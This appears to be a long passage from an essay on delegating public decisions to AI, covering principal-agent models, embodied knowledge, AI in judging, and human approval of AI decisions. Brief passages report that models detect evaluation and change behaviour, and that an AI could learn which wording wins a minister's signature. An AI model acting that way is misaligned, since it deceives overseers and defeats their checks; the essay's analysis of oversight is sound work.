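- With advice, it is (0.3 × 0.3² + 0.7 × 0.7²) ÷ 12, or about 0.031.
- If the council lets the system set the budget, every budget is 10 million too high and the loss is 0.1², or 0.01.

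One word of advice therefore removes more than half of the loss, but delegating the decision removes almost nine-tenths of it.

### When to hand over the decision

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that this result holds more widely. A principal does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by asking for its advice, as long as the conflict between their aims is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

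In the flood example, the council's loss is the square of the bias if it delegates and the variance of the right sum if it decides alone. Delegation is therefore better than deciding alone if the bias is smaller than the standard deviation, about 29 million euros. Delegation also beats advice whenever the system can give any credible advice, which requires a bias below 25 million. With two intervals, the loss from advice is the square of the bias plus 1/48. The first term equals the loss from delegation, and the 1/48 comes from the vagueness of the advice.

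If the council's own engineers had already narrowed the right sum to between 40 and 60 million, the standard deviation would be about 6 million, and a system that overspends by 10 million should not set the budget. The council has more reason to keep the decision as it learns more for itself.

A council might prefer to let the system decide but keep a veto. Dessein found that a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the principal's and agent's interests conflict extremely. This is probably because an agent that expects a veto proposes what will pass, so its proposals reveal less of what it knows.

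Dessein's result assumes that the expert's knowledge is fixed. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied problems in which the expert chooses what to learn, and found that advice outperforms delegation in these problems. One explanation is that an adviser who has to persuade someone has reason to investigate what that person cares about. This matters for AI systems that run their own searches. A system free to set the flood budget might study only worst-case storms, whereas one that has to convince the council might also look at what the money would do for schools.

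### Keeping the title and losing the decision

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority from real authority, which is effective control over a decision. In their model, a principal and an agent look for a project. The candidates look alike at first, and at least one would do serious harm. Each party can work to find out what the projects are worth, and learns either everything or nothing.

A principal with formal authority picks the project they like best if they become informed. If they remain uninformed, they accept the agent's proposal, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and the agent's favourite usually benefits the principal too. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and it gives the agent real authority.

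Suppose a minister's favourite project is worth 100 to the minister, and the AI system's favourite is worth 70 to the minister on average. The system is informed nine times in ten, but the minister has time to become informed only one time in ten. In 100 cases, the minister makes an independent choice in 10, rubber-stamps the system's proposal in 81 and has nothing to approve in 9. How much the minister's formal authority is worth follows from comparing the model's payoffs with and without it, holding both parties' effort constant:

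value of formal authority = *m* × *a* × (1 − *c*) × *V*

The minister is informed with probability *m* and the agent with probability *a*. The minister's favourite project is worth *V* to the minister, and the agent's favourite is worth a share *c* of that. The right to overrule the agent is then worth *m* × *a* × (1 − *c*) × *V*. If *m* = 0.1, *a* = 0.9, *c* = 0.7 and *V* = 100, the right is worth 2.7. If the minister were informed nine times in ten, it would be worth 24.3. A minister who can never become informed still holds the right, but it is worth nothing.

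The speed gap creates overload and urgency, which both leave principals less informed. Aghion and Tirole also observe that company directors who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have to rubber-stamp them. A cabinet that first sees a proposal in the AI system's summary is in much the same position.

Aghion and Tirole also conclude that a firm does best when its managers are somewhat overloaded, because subordinates who expect less interference put more effort into finding good projects. This probably does not apply to AI. Software does not usually search less carefully because a minister has overruled it, so an overloaded government would lose control without gaining extra effort.

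The model also implies that the more capable an agent is, the closer its aims must be to its principal's before it has any reason to help the principal check its work. An agent gains from having an informed principal only if the share of its greatest possible benefit that it gets from the principal's favourite project exceeds its own chance of being informed. An agent that is informed half the time must therefore get more than half of that benefit from the principal's choice, and one that is informed 95% of the time must get more than 95%.

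In another model, by Deimen and Szalay, the informed party gives honest conclusions but not the observations behind them, and the other party takes the advice at face value. The informed party then gets its way regardless of who has the formal right to decide.

### When nobody knows the bias

In the flood example, the council knew that the system aimed 10 million too high. People can often roughly guess a human expert's bias from the expert's career, employer or party. An AI system's bias may come from its training data, its developer's instructions or the wording of a question, and it may differ between flood defences and pensions.

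Testing can help, since an office can give a system the same tender a thousand times and change only the bidder's name, which no human official would tolerate. But Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Full access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, does not solve this, so a good test result may show only how the system behaves when tested.

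*Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) found that Dessein's conclusion can reverse when the better-informed party's bias is uncertain. A decision-maker may then do better to keep control and ask for advice than to delegate.

Suppose the council knows that the system aims 25 million too high. No advice is credible, and delegation gives a loss of 0.25², or about 0.063, which is still better than the 0.083 from deciding alone. Now suppose the council knows only that the system is off by 25 million, and that too high and too low are equally likely. If the system asks for 40 million, the right sum is either 15 or 65 million, so the council's best guess is the 40 million requested. A request for more than 75 million can come only from a system that aims too high, since the right sum is never above 100 million. The right sum must then lie between 50 and 100 million, so the council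 spends 75 million. By the same logic, it never spends less than 25 million. The loss from advice falls to about 0.042, which is lower than the loss from delegation.

The council may also be unsure of the size of the bias. Suppose it thinks there is a 95% chance that the system aims 10 million too high and a 5% chance that it aims 100 million too high. The expected loss from delegation is now 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.06. This is six times as much as before, and most of it comes from the unlikely case. The expected loss from advice is only about 0.035, because the worst the system can do is report "high", and the council then spends about 63 million.

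The table compares these cases and adds the option of letting the system decide within fixed limits. All losses are on the same scale as before.

| System's bias (million euros) | Council decides alone | Council takes advice | System decides freely | System decides within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 too high | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 (at most 90) |
| 25 too high | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 (at most 75) |
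| 25 too high or too low, equally likely | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.042 (between 25 and 75) |
| 10 too high (95% likely) or 100 too high (5% likely) | 0.083 | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.018 (at most 80) |

Limits do at least as well as advice in every row, and they help most when there is a small chance of a very large bias. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* supports this in a more general model. If the principal dislikes large errors strongly enough, the best contract is a single ceiling for all agents, so the principal doesn't need to work out how biased its agent is. But it still needs a rough idea of what a reasonable budget is, and a council that got that idea from the system would again be relying on advice.

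*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave when they do not know whether an adviser's interests match their own. In Amsterdam, 466 participants played managers and workers. Only the worker knew which of four situations had arisen. In three of them both players preferred the same project, and in the fourth their interests clashed. Managers who could delegate the decision kept it 63% to 71% of the time, depending on how likely a clash was.

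When the managers kept the decision, workers mostly told the truth if interests matched. When interests clashed, workers disclosed this in only 2% to 12% of their messages. Where a clash was most likely, managers would have earned more by ignoring the workers and always choosing the same project. The participants were people playing for money, so the percentages do not carry over to AI systems. The pattern is still a warning against trusting a system because of its record. Even a thousand honest answers on matters where its aims match the council's are little evidence that it will be honest on the next matter, where their aims may differ.

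Asking for evidence is only a partial remedy. The system used by Abu Dhabi's Executive Council links its summaries to the original papers, which guards against invented facts, but a summary can still mislead by leaving facts out. *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2020) shows that even when experts can disclose only verifiable information, some can get exactly the outcome they want if the decision-maker does not know which way they lean. A second adviser might supply what the first left out, but Park and Squintani (2025) show that a leader may have to exclude a loyal adviser to keep a better-informed one truthful.

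Two other assumptions in the standard model are doubtful for AI. According to Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, the case for delegation also depends on the adviser knowing the state of the world fully and the principal having no private information. AI systems make mistakes, and a councillor who has lived through a flood may know things about it that the system does not. In either case, advice can be better than delegation.

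### Ministers and their officials

The sociologist Max Weber described the split between formal authority and actual control decades before economists modelled it. He compared a minister facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts, and thought that officials protected their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret. Aghion and Tirole, who built on this work, cite his observation that officials can largely control the machinery of government without owning any of it.

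Much of this applies to AI. A minister with too many files signs someone else's draft, whether a civil servant or a program wrote it.

The comparison is weaker for learning an adviser's bias. After a few years, a minister may know that a certain official always asks for a fifth too much and can discount every request accordingly, which is close to the standard model's assumption that the bias is known. But an AI supplier can replace the model behind a system overnight, and the minister's experience with the old one may then be misleading. One official may also quietly warn the minister about another's figures, but a second copy of the same AI model is unlikely to warn the minister about the first.

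Ownership is another difference between officials and AI systems. When a minister dismisses an official, the government keeps the files and the office, but if it drops its AI supplier, it may lose the whole system. Some of the real authority may therefore belong to the supplier, which neither advises the minister nor appears in the economists' models.

Rost warns that the relationship between principal and agent could invert, with the agent understanding the principal far better than the reverse. Officials have always studied their ministers, but it takes them years. An AI system could compare all the memos a minister has signed with all those the minister sent back, and work out which wording gets a signature.

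Governments may be better off than in Weber's day on one point, secrecy. An official can hide a file or claim to have forgotten a conversation, but a government that runs its own AI system can keep a record of everything the system reads and writes. But using that record takes time and expertise, which the minister already lacked.

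## What embodied experience adds to judgement

People who object that AI has no body may mean any of three things. The system may lack knowledge that only bodies acquire, and people often have in mind someone with such knowledge, like the councillor who has lived through a flood. It may lack a stake, because the consequences of the decision cannot affect it. Or it may lack standing, the right to judge people whose condition it does not share.

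Someone can have relevant knowledge, a stake in a decision, or the standing to help make it without having the others. Suppose a minister is deciding whether to close a small town's hospital. A nurse who worked there for twenty years and then emigrated has the knowledge but no stake. A family that moved to the town last week has a stake, though they hardly know the hospital. A voter from another region may have little knowledge or stake and still have standing as a citizen of the same country. An AI system that interviewed every patient might acquire much of the nurse's knowledge and still have no stake.

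### Knowledge that is hard to write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell, and called this knowledge tacit. One of his examples was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. Polanyi worked out that, for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn must vary inversely with the square of the speed, so at half the speed the turn has to be four times as sharp. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and memorising it would not teach a learner to stay upright.

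Machines can have some tacit knowledge, since engineers have built robots that balance on bicycles. But those robots have sensors and motors and can correct themselves as they ride. A system that has only read about cycling is more like the learner who knows only the rule for balancing. In government, a social worker might be using similar tacit knowledge when they sense on a doorstep that something is wrong in a house but can't say why.

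Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central economic planning, that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers. Statistics cannot convey such knowledge to a planner, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should decide, using prices to learn about the rest of the economy.

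This argument depends much less on bodies than Polanyi's does. A modern ship can report its free space every minute, and an AI system could match that space with cargo across an ocean. Sensors help less with facts that people have a reason to hide. A family may not tell the benefits office that a grandmother minds the children for cash, even though the neighbours all know.

The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), used the Greek word *mētis* for practical skill that people build by dealing with changing local conditions. For example, a captain who has crossed an ocean hands the ship to a local pilot, who knows the harbour's currents and sandbanks. Scott also described what can happen when a state ignores such skill. German foresters of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries measured woods by the timber they yielded, so they replaced mixed woodland with rows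 of a single species. The first crop grew well, but the next was often poor because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile.

Those foresters could walk among the trees, but they went wrong because they managed the forest by what they had chosen to count. A ministry without any AI can make the same mistake. An AI system makes it more likely, since it may have only the records. Hearings and local discretion are the traditional ways of giving decision-makers the knowledge that the records leave out.

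Experience has its own limits. The councillor knows what one flood was like in one house, for someone with a particular income and state of health. A system that has read ten thousand survivors' accounts may have a better idea of what the next family will need, even though it has never been cold or wet. But those accounts leave out survivors who were too ill, too busy or too distrustful to give one.

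### Who has taken in more data?

Measured in words, as is usual, language models have had far more to learn from than any person. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. Chinchilla, an earlier language model, learned from about a trillion tokens, roughly 17,000 times as many.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who wants AI to learn from video, estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes alone as all the text on the internet contains. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he puts that text at about 10¹⁴ bytes, which a person would need some 400,000 years to read.

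The arithmetic is plausible. A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has had about 16,000 waking hours, or 58 million seconds, by the age of four. To reach 10¹⁴ bytes, the eyes would have to deliver about 1.7 million bytes a second. But bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, because a child who stares at a wall keeps receiving nearly the same picture. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at 10 bits per second. At that rate, everything the child has done in those four years would come to about 72 million bytes, less than a millionth of what the eyes took in.

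LeCun's comparison shows that text leaves out an enormous source of information, but not that people will keep their lead. A thousand cameras in a city, each recording as much per second as a child's eyes, would match the child's four years in about 16 hours. A learner also doesn't always need that much. Scientific American describes a model that learned from 61 hours of footage from a camera on a child's head, paired with transcripts of nearby speech. It correctly matched many words with pictures and came close to the accuracy of two models that had learned from far more language.

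A camera only watches, however. A child also pushes the cup off the table to see what happens.

### How much language can replace

If bodies teach people things that text does not, language models should do worse on words for sensations and movements than on other words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 4,442 words. Volunteers in earlier studies had rated the words on 18 scales, and four models rated them under matching instructions. Seven scales measured qualities not tied to a particular sensation or movement, such as how exciting a word is. Six measured how far people experience the thing through a given sense, and five measured how far they experience it through actions with a given part of the body, such as the legs or torso.

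The researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another.

| Type of scale | Comparisons (four models on each scale) | Models matched people |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 |

All six matches on the sensory and motor scales came from GPT-4, which, unlike GPT-3.5, had learned from images as well as text. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported how closely each model's ratings followed people's, where 1 means an identical ranking of the words. On the visual scale the figure rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4, while for actions with the foot or leg it rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. The gains were largest on the scales most closely related to vision, but this cannot prove that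 the images caused the improvement, because the two models differ in other ways too.

Some of the gap therefore comes from what developers give their models, which they can change. Developers can also narrow the gap without adding any senses. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a study in which extra training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance. A model trained this way to rate how a fall feels in the legs gets better at predicting what people report, though it has never experienced a fall. For many kinds of advice, such predictions may be all a government needs.

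Newer models show a subtler difference. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties or situations that each word brings to mind. People had done the same task before. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups (senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social matters, and mere word associations) and measured how well the models' mix for each word matched the human mix. Two groups of people would have had a correlation of about 0.97, but the best model reached only 0.37. Models relied heavily on word associations and mentioned emotions and inner states less often than people did. Larger models were not reliably better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

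The same models did much better when the researchers asked them to rate how strongly they related a noun to a named dimension, such as emotion, colour or morality. The best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. So the models had much of the knowledge but did not include it unprompted. Listing associations is very different from writing policy, but an AI adviser might similarly leave grief out of a report on cemetery closures unless someone in the office notices the omission and asks about it.

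Qiu (2025) is more optimistic about what models can learn from language alone. The study found that human-like concepts can emerge in a model trained only to predict text, and that these concepts align with people's judgements and with patterns of brain activity. The two findings are compatible, because a model can organise concepts much as people do and still mention different things first.

### An appeal before judges and a language model

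Ratings of words reveal little about how a system would decide a case. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) describes a better test, an experiment in which 31 American federal judges considered an appeal in an international war crimes case. The researchers independently varied whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the file made the defendant sympathetic or unsympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more. The rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character.

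In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to the language model GPT-4o and found the reverse. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. They tried to make it behave more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the model would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

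*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) reports that 91 students at elite American law schools followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as the model did, so the model's lack of a body may not be why it ignored sympathy. Like the model, the students had learned law mostly from texts. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that AI learns the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions. The 31 judges left sympathy out of their written reasons, so a model that learned from such reasons would have had little chance to pick it up.

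Even the evidence on the human judges is weak, because the 31 judges were split into four groups of only about eight. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected them. The finding that precedent had little influence has held up better. Spamann (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, found no effect of precedent among 299 judges from seven countries.

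The finding about AI has more support. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the law against what seemed just in the circumstances. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded legal rules when told to do justice. Prompts about sympathy made the models somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people. All three models are more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

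Whether rigidity is a fault depends on how sympathy affects human judges' decisions. Posner and Saran see the ability to depart from a rule as a strength, because it lets judges avoid morally or socially bad outcomes. Someone who has been in debt may understand why a tenant did not open a letter from the court, but a strict rule about deadlines does not take that into account. Sympathy can just as easily favour a defendant who is good-looking or speaks like the judge, though, and the experiment cannot distinguish mercy from favouritism.

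Having a body also brings influences on judgement that nobody would defend, such as hunger and loyalty to a sports team, which a language model doesn't have. In Norton and Rapoport's *Cyber-U* (2025), Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, recalls that new judges learn to watch for the effects of being hungry or tired. McKinney's *How to hack a judge's brain with science* describes a study of juvenile courts in Louisiana, where Black children received harsher sentences after a popular local football team unexpectedly lost.

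An AI can still pick up people's biases from what they write. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that a prestigious occupation improved models' view of a person less than it improved people's. But the models were more prone than people to the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of someone's character because that person has been wronged.

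The strongest case for AI sentencing comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), in which every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. This is good evidence of consistency, which matters to a defendant who might otherwise be assigned a harsh judge. The study treats it as a sign of accuracy, but the evidence for that is weaker, because if most judges are too severe with a certain crime, a model that stays close to their average will be too severe as well.

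### Having something to lose

A stake in the outcome might improve people's decisions by giving them a motive to take care, and it may also be part of how they manage to choose at all. The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued for the second possibility in *Descartes' Error* (1994). A patient he called Elliot had lost part of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he made ruinous decisions about work and money, and described the results with little sign of feeling.

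Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When people consider an option, their bodies partly re-create the state, such as a tightening stomach, that followed similar choices in the past. The feeling marks the option as good or bad, which narrows the choices before reasoning begins. He allowed that the brain can sometimes simulate this state without involving the body.

Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues tested the idea with a card game now known as the Iowa gambling task. Players draw from four decks. Two pay $100 a card but impose penalties averaging $1,250 in every ten cards, for a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 a card, with penalties of $250 in every ten, for a net gain of $250. Most healthy players gradually move to the $50 decks. Patients with damage like Elliot's tend to keep choosing the $100 decks.

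In a 1997 experiment with ten healthy players and six patients, the researchers also measured how much each player sweated. The healthy players began to choose better, and to sweat more when about to reach for a bad deck, before they could explain what was wrong with it. The patients had no such reaction, and some kept choosing badly even after they had worked out which decks were bad.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this in 2004. They suspected that the original questions had been too vague to bring out what players knew, so they repeated the game with more precise ones. Players who chose well could nearly always report enough about the decks to explain their choices, and often knew the best deck before they consistently chose it. If so, an unconscious bodily signal isn't needed to explain their success. Bechara and his colleagues replied that markers need not work unconsciously.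 That is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it gives up the claim of unconscious guidance that had made the gambling results striking.

A simpler explanation for the patients' choices is that the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players have to unlearn a preference for them. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses came early, patients with this kind of damage did as well as healthy people.

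A short program that keeps a running average for each deck would win the game without a body, but a programmer would have to tell it that money counts. The part of Damasio's argument most relevant to AI is its account of what makes results matter. Elliot could list the options and their likely results, but they did not seem to matter to him. Much of what makes results matter to people comes from the body, whereas an AI system's priorities come from its training and instructions. Whether the system gives enough weight to the closure of a hospital therefore depends on its developers and the officials who instruct it.

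A personal stake in a decision can make an official more careful, but it can also bias them. Legal systems bar judges from cases in which they have a personal interest, and Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presents the lack of cousins of Diella, his government's AI minister, as a qualification. People usually want officials to have a general stake in the community and no special stake in the matter at hand. An AI system easily meets the second requirement but fails the first. Human officials can fail the first too, as when a minister who uses a private clinic closes a public hospital.

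### The standing to judge

A system's knowledge does not determine whether it has the right to judge. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, compares law with surgery. Patients do not much care whether a person or a robot performed a successful operation, but the authority of law may depend on how people take part in making it. Avery examines the argument that law requires first-person moral judgement. On that view, a machine that copied human legal reasoning perfectly would still not produce law in the full sense. Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, likewise argues that AI cannot take over a judge's role, even if its opinions sound like a judge's.

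Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offered a more specific reason in 2019, which they called role-reversibility. They argued that in a democracy, those who judge others should also be subject to judgement. Unlike an AI system, a judge who sends someone to prison could one day be tried and imprisoned under the same law, and so has to think of the defendant's position as one the judge could be in.

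Few people would have standing to judge others if it required sharing their exact condition. Male legislators vote on maternity care, and legislators too old to serve can vote to conscript the young. Role-reversibility is a weaker requirement, that the law could in principle be used against the person applying it, but the older legislators fail even that. People do all share a general exposure to illness, ageing and death, and to the power of the state. This is a reason to want a human judge in a murder trial, but a much weaker reason to want one for a parking permit, where the applicant mostly wants a quick and correct answer.

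Better sensors and training can add to a system's knowledge, but they don't give it the standing to decide. An accountable person can supply that standing by making the decision, provided they actually judge the case.

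## Requiring a person to approve each decision

The simplest way to make an accountable person judge each case is to require that person's approval before any decision takes effect. Governments and companies usually try this first. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes to its software (The Straits Times, *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*).

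### What a reviewer needs

Approval works as a check only if the reviewer would notice a bad decision and stop it. Suppose an AI system recommends ending a man's disability benefit, and an official has to approve. The official needs enough time to read the file and some information that did not come from the system, such as a letter from the man's doctor. They also need to be able to judge whether his condition meets the rules, and to have both the power to refuse and the willingness to use it.

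Each of the three gaps removes at least one of these conditions. The speed gap leaves reviewers too little time, because the system can produce far more decisions than they can read. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, says human oversight of algorithms often fails partly because overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School's *In the Media* (2025)).

If the system chose which documents to summarise, an official who reads only the summary has no independent information for checking its recommendation. With a wider gap, the official also lacks the competence to judge it. Rost argues that once an agent is far more capable than its overseers, safeguards that used to be independent start to fail together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge its work.

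Human reviewers are there partly to supply the embodied experience the system lacks. An official who sees only the file has the same records as the system, and little chance to use that experience without meeting the person affected by the decision. Refusing to approve the system's decision is also riskier for the official because the system has nothing to lose. An official who wrongly overrules it has to explain why, while one who agreed with it can blame the software.

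Approval can be useless if even one condition is missing. A specialist who has a free afternoon and the doctor's letter will not stop many bad decisions if their manager treats every refusal as a delay.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including software that helps authorities decide who gets welfare benefits. *Article 14* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

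The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context, so a supervisor with a stop button may sometimes be enough. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

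These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force.

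Article 14 covers fairly well the overseers' competence and their power to refuse, and another article requires the organisation using the system to give them training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or requires evidence from outside the system. An office could therefore train its staff, give them an override button and still allow them only ten seconds per file.

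Compliance is also hard to check, a problem that *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) takes up. An inspector can easily see whether a stop button exists, but finding out whether overseers interpret outputs correctly requires testing them. An office could slip in cases with known mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test luggage screeners in a similar way, by adding fake weapons to X-ray images.

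### A risk score in court

In State v. Loomis (2016), a Wisconsin court tried to limit an automated system to an advisory role. Eric Loomis had challenged his prison sentence, arguing that the judge violated his right to due process by using his score from COMPAS, the tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that would support the sentence on their own. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it.

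These limits are sensible, but it is hard to tell whether a judge has obeyed them. The judge who sentenced Loomis mentioned the risk tools when ruling out probation, and later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. That may well be true, because Loomis had a long record and the crime was serious, but people who have seen a score cannot easily tell what they would have decided without it. Judges must write down other reasons for the sentence, but those may differ from what moved them. In Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes experiment, the judges' written reasons did not mention the defendant's character, although it seemed to affect their decisions.

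The court also noted that Wisconsin's corrections department expects its own staff to disagree with such scores in about 10% of cases. An expected rate like this helps supervisors spot reviewers who never disagree. They should then check whether the tool is unusually good or the reviewers are approving its scores without scrutiny.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

In a study by the carmaker Volvo, drivers on a test track supervised a car that steered itself very reliably for 30 minutes. The car in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the automation would not respond to, so the driver had to act. Victor and Tivesten report in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* that 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders had kept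 their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

The drivers had time and could see the danger, so two of the conditions for effective review were met. They seem to have expected the car to handle it, even though they had received clear warnings. This is a bad sign for rules that rely on awareness, as Article 14 partly does. In related experiments, nobody crashed when the car signaled the driver to take over shortly before the hazard appeared. People may therefore do much better when a system alerts them to intervene than when they have to notice the need themselves, but a system can't alert them to an error it hasn't detected.

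Mistakes are also easier to miss when they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. As an office's AI system improves, its reviewers may therefore get worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

### Cognitive surrender

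The Volvo drivers were supervising a physical task. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on reasoning with 1,372 people. It uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny.

Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others.

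In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the assistant, which they did on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle.

| Share of puzzles solved | Without AI | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
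| Second experiment, no time limit | 47% | 80% | 20% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 33% | 71% | 12% |

In the second experiment, the figures with AI are for people who consulted the assistant at least twice, and the figures without it come from a single puzzle that all participants did alone.

The 80% figure overstates the effect. More than half of the people working alone got the puzzles wrong, so some of those counted as following a wrong answer would probably have reached it themselves. The drop from 46% to 32% is better evidence of harm, although it includes puzzles on which people never asked the assistant. The assistant was also wrong about half the time, far more often than any system an office would knowingly use.

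Confidence is perhaps the bigger problem for approval. People with the assistant rated their confidence 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it. Their ratings did not fall significantly when more of the assistant's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were correct, which weakened the effect but did not remove it. Officials who approve benefit claims, by contrast, often never learn which approvals were mistaken.

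Relying on AI may also erode the skills people need to judge the decisions they approve. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Airlines have had the same worry for decades, and The Straits Times notes that they train pilots in how automation can fail and encourage them to fly by hand now and then.

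AI also changes the workload. The same article mentions an eight-month study of an American technology company in which generative AI raised productivity but also brought mental fatigue, burnout and weaker decisions. A reviewer who has enough time to check each decision can still run out of attention.

### When review adds mistakes

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether a person and an AI system together do better than either alone, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as an approving official does.

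On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54.

In one set of experiments with the same design, people using an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI.

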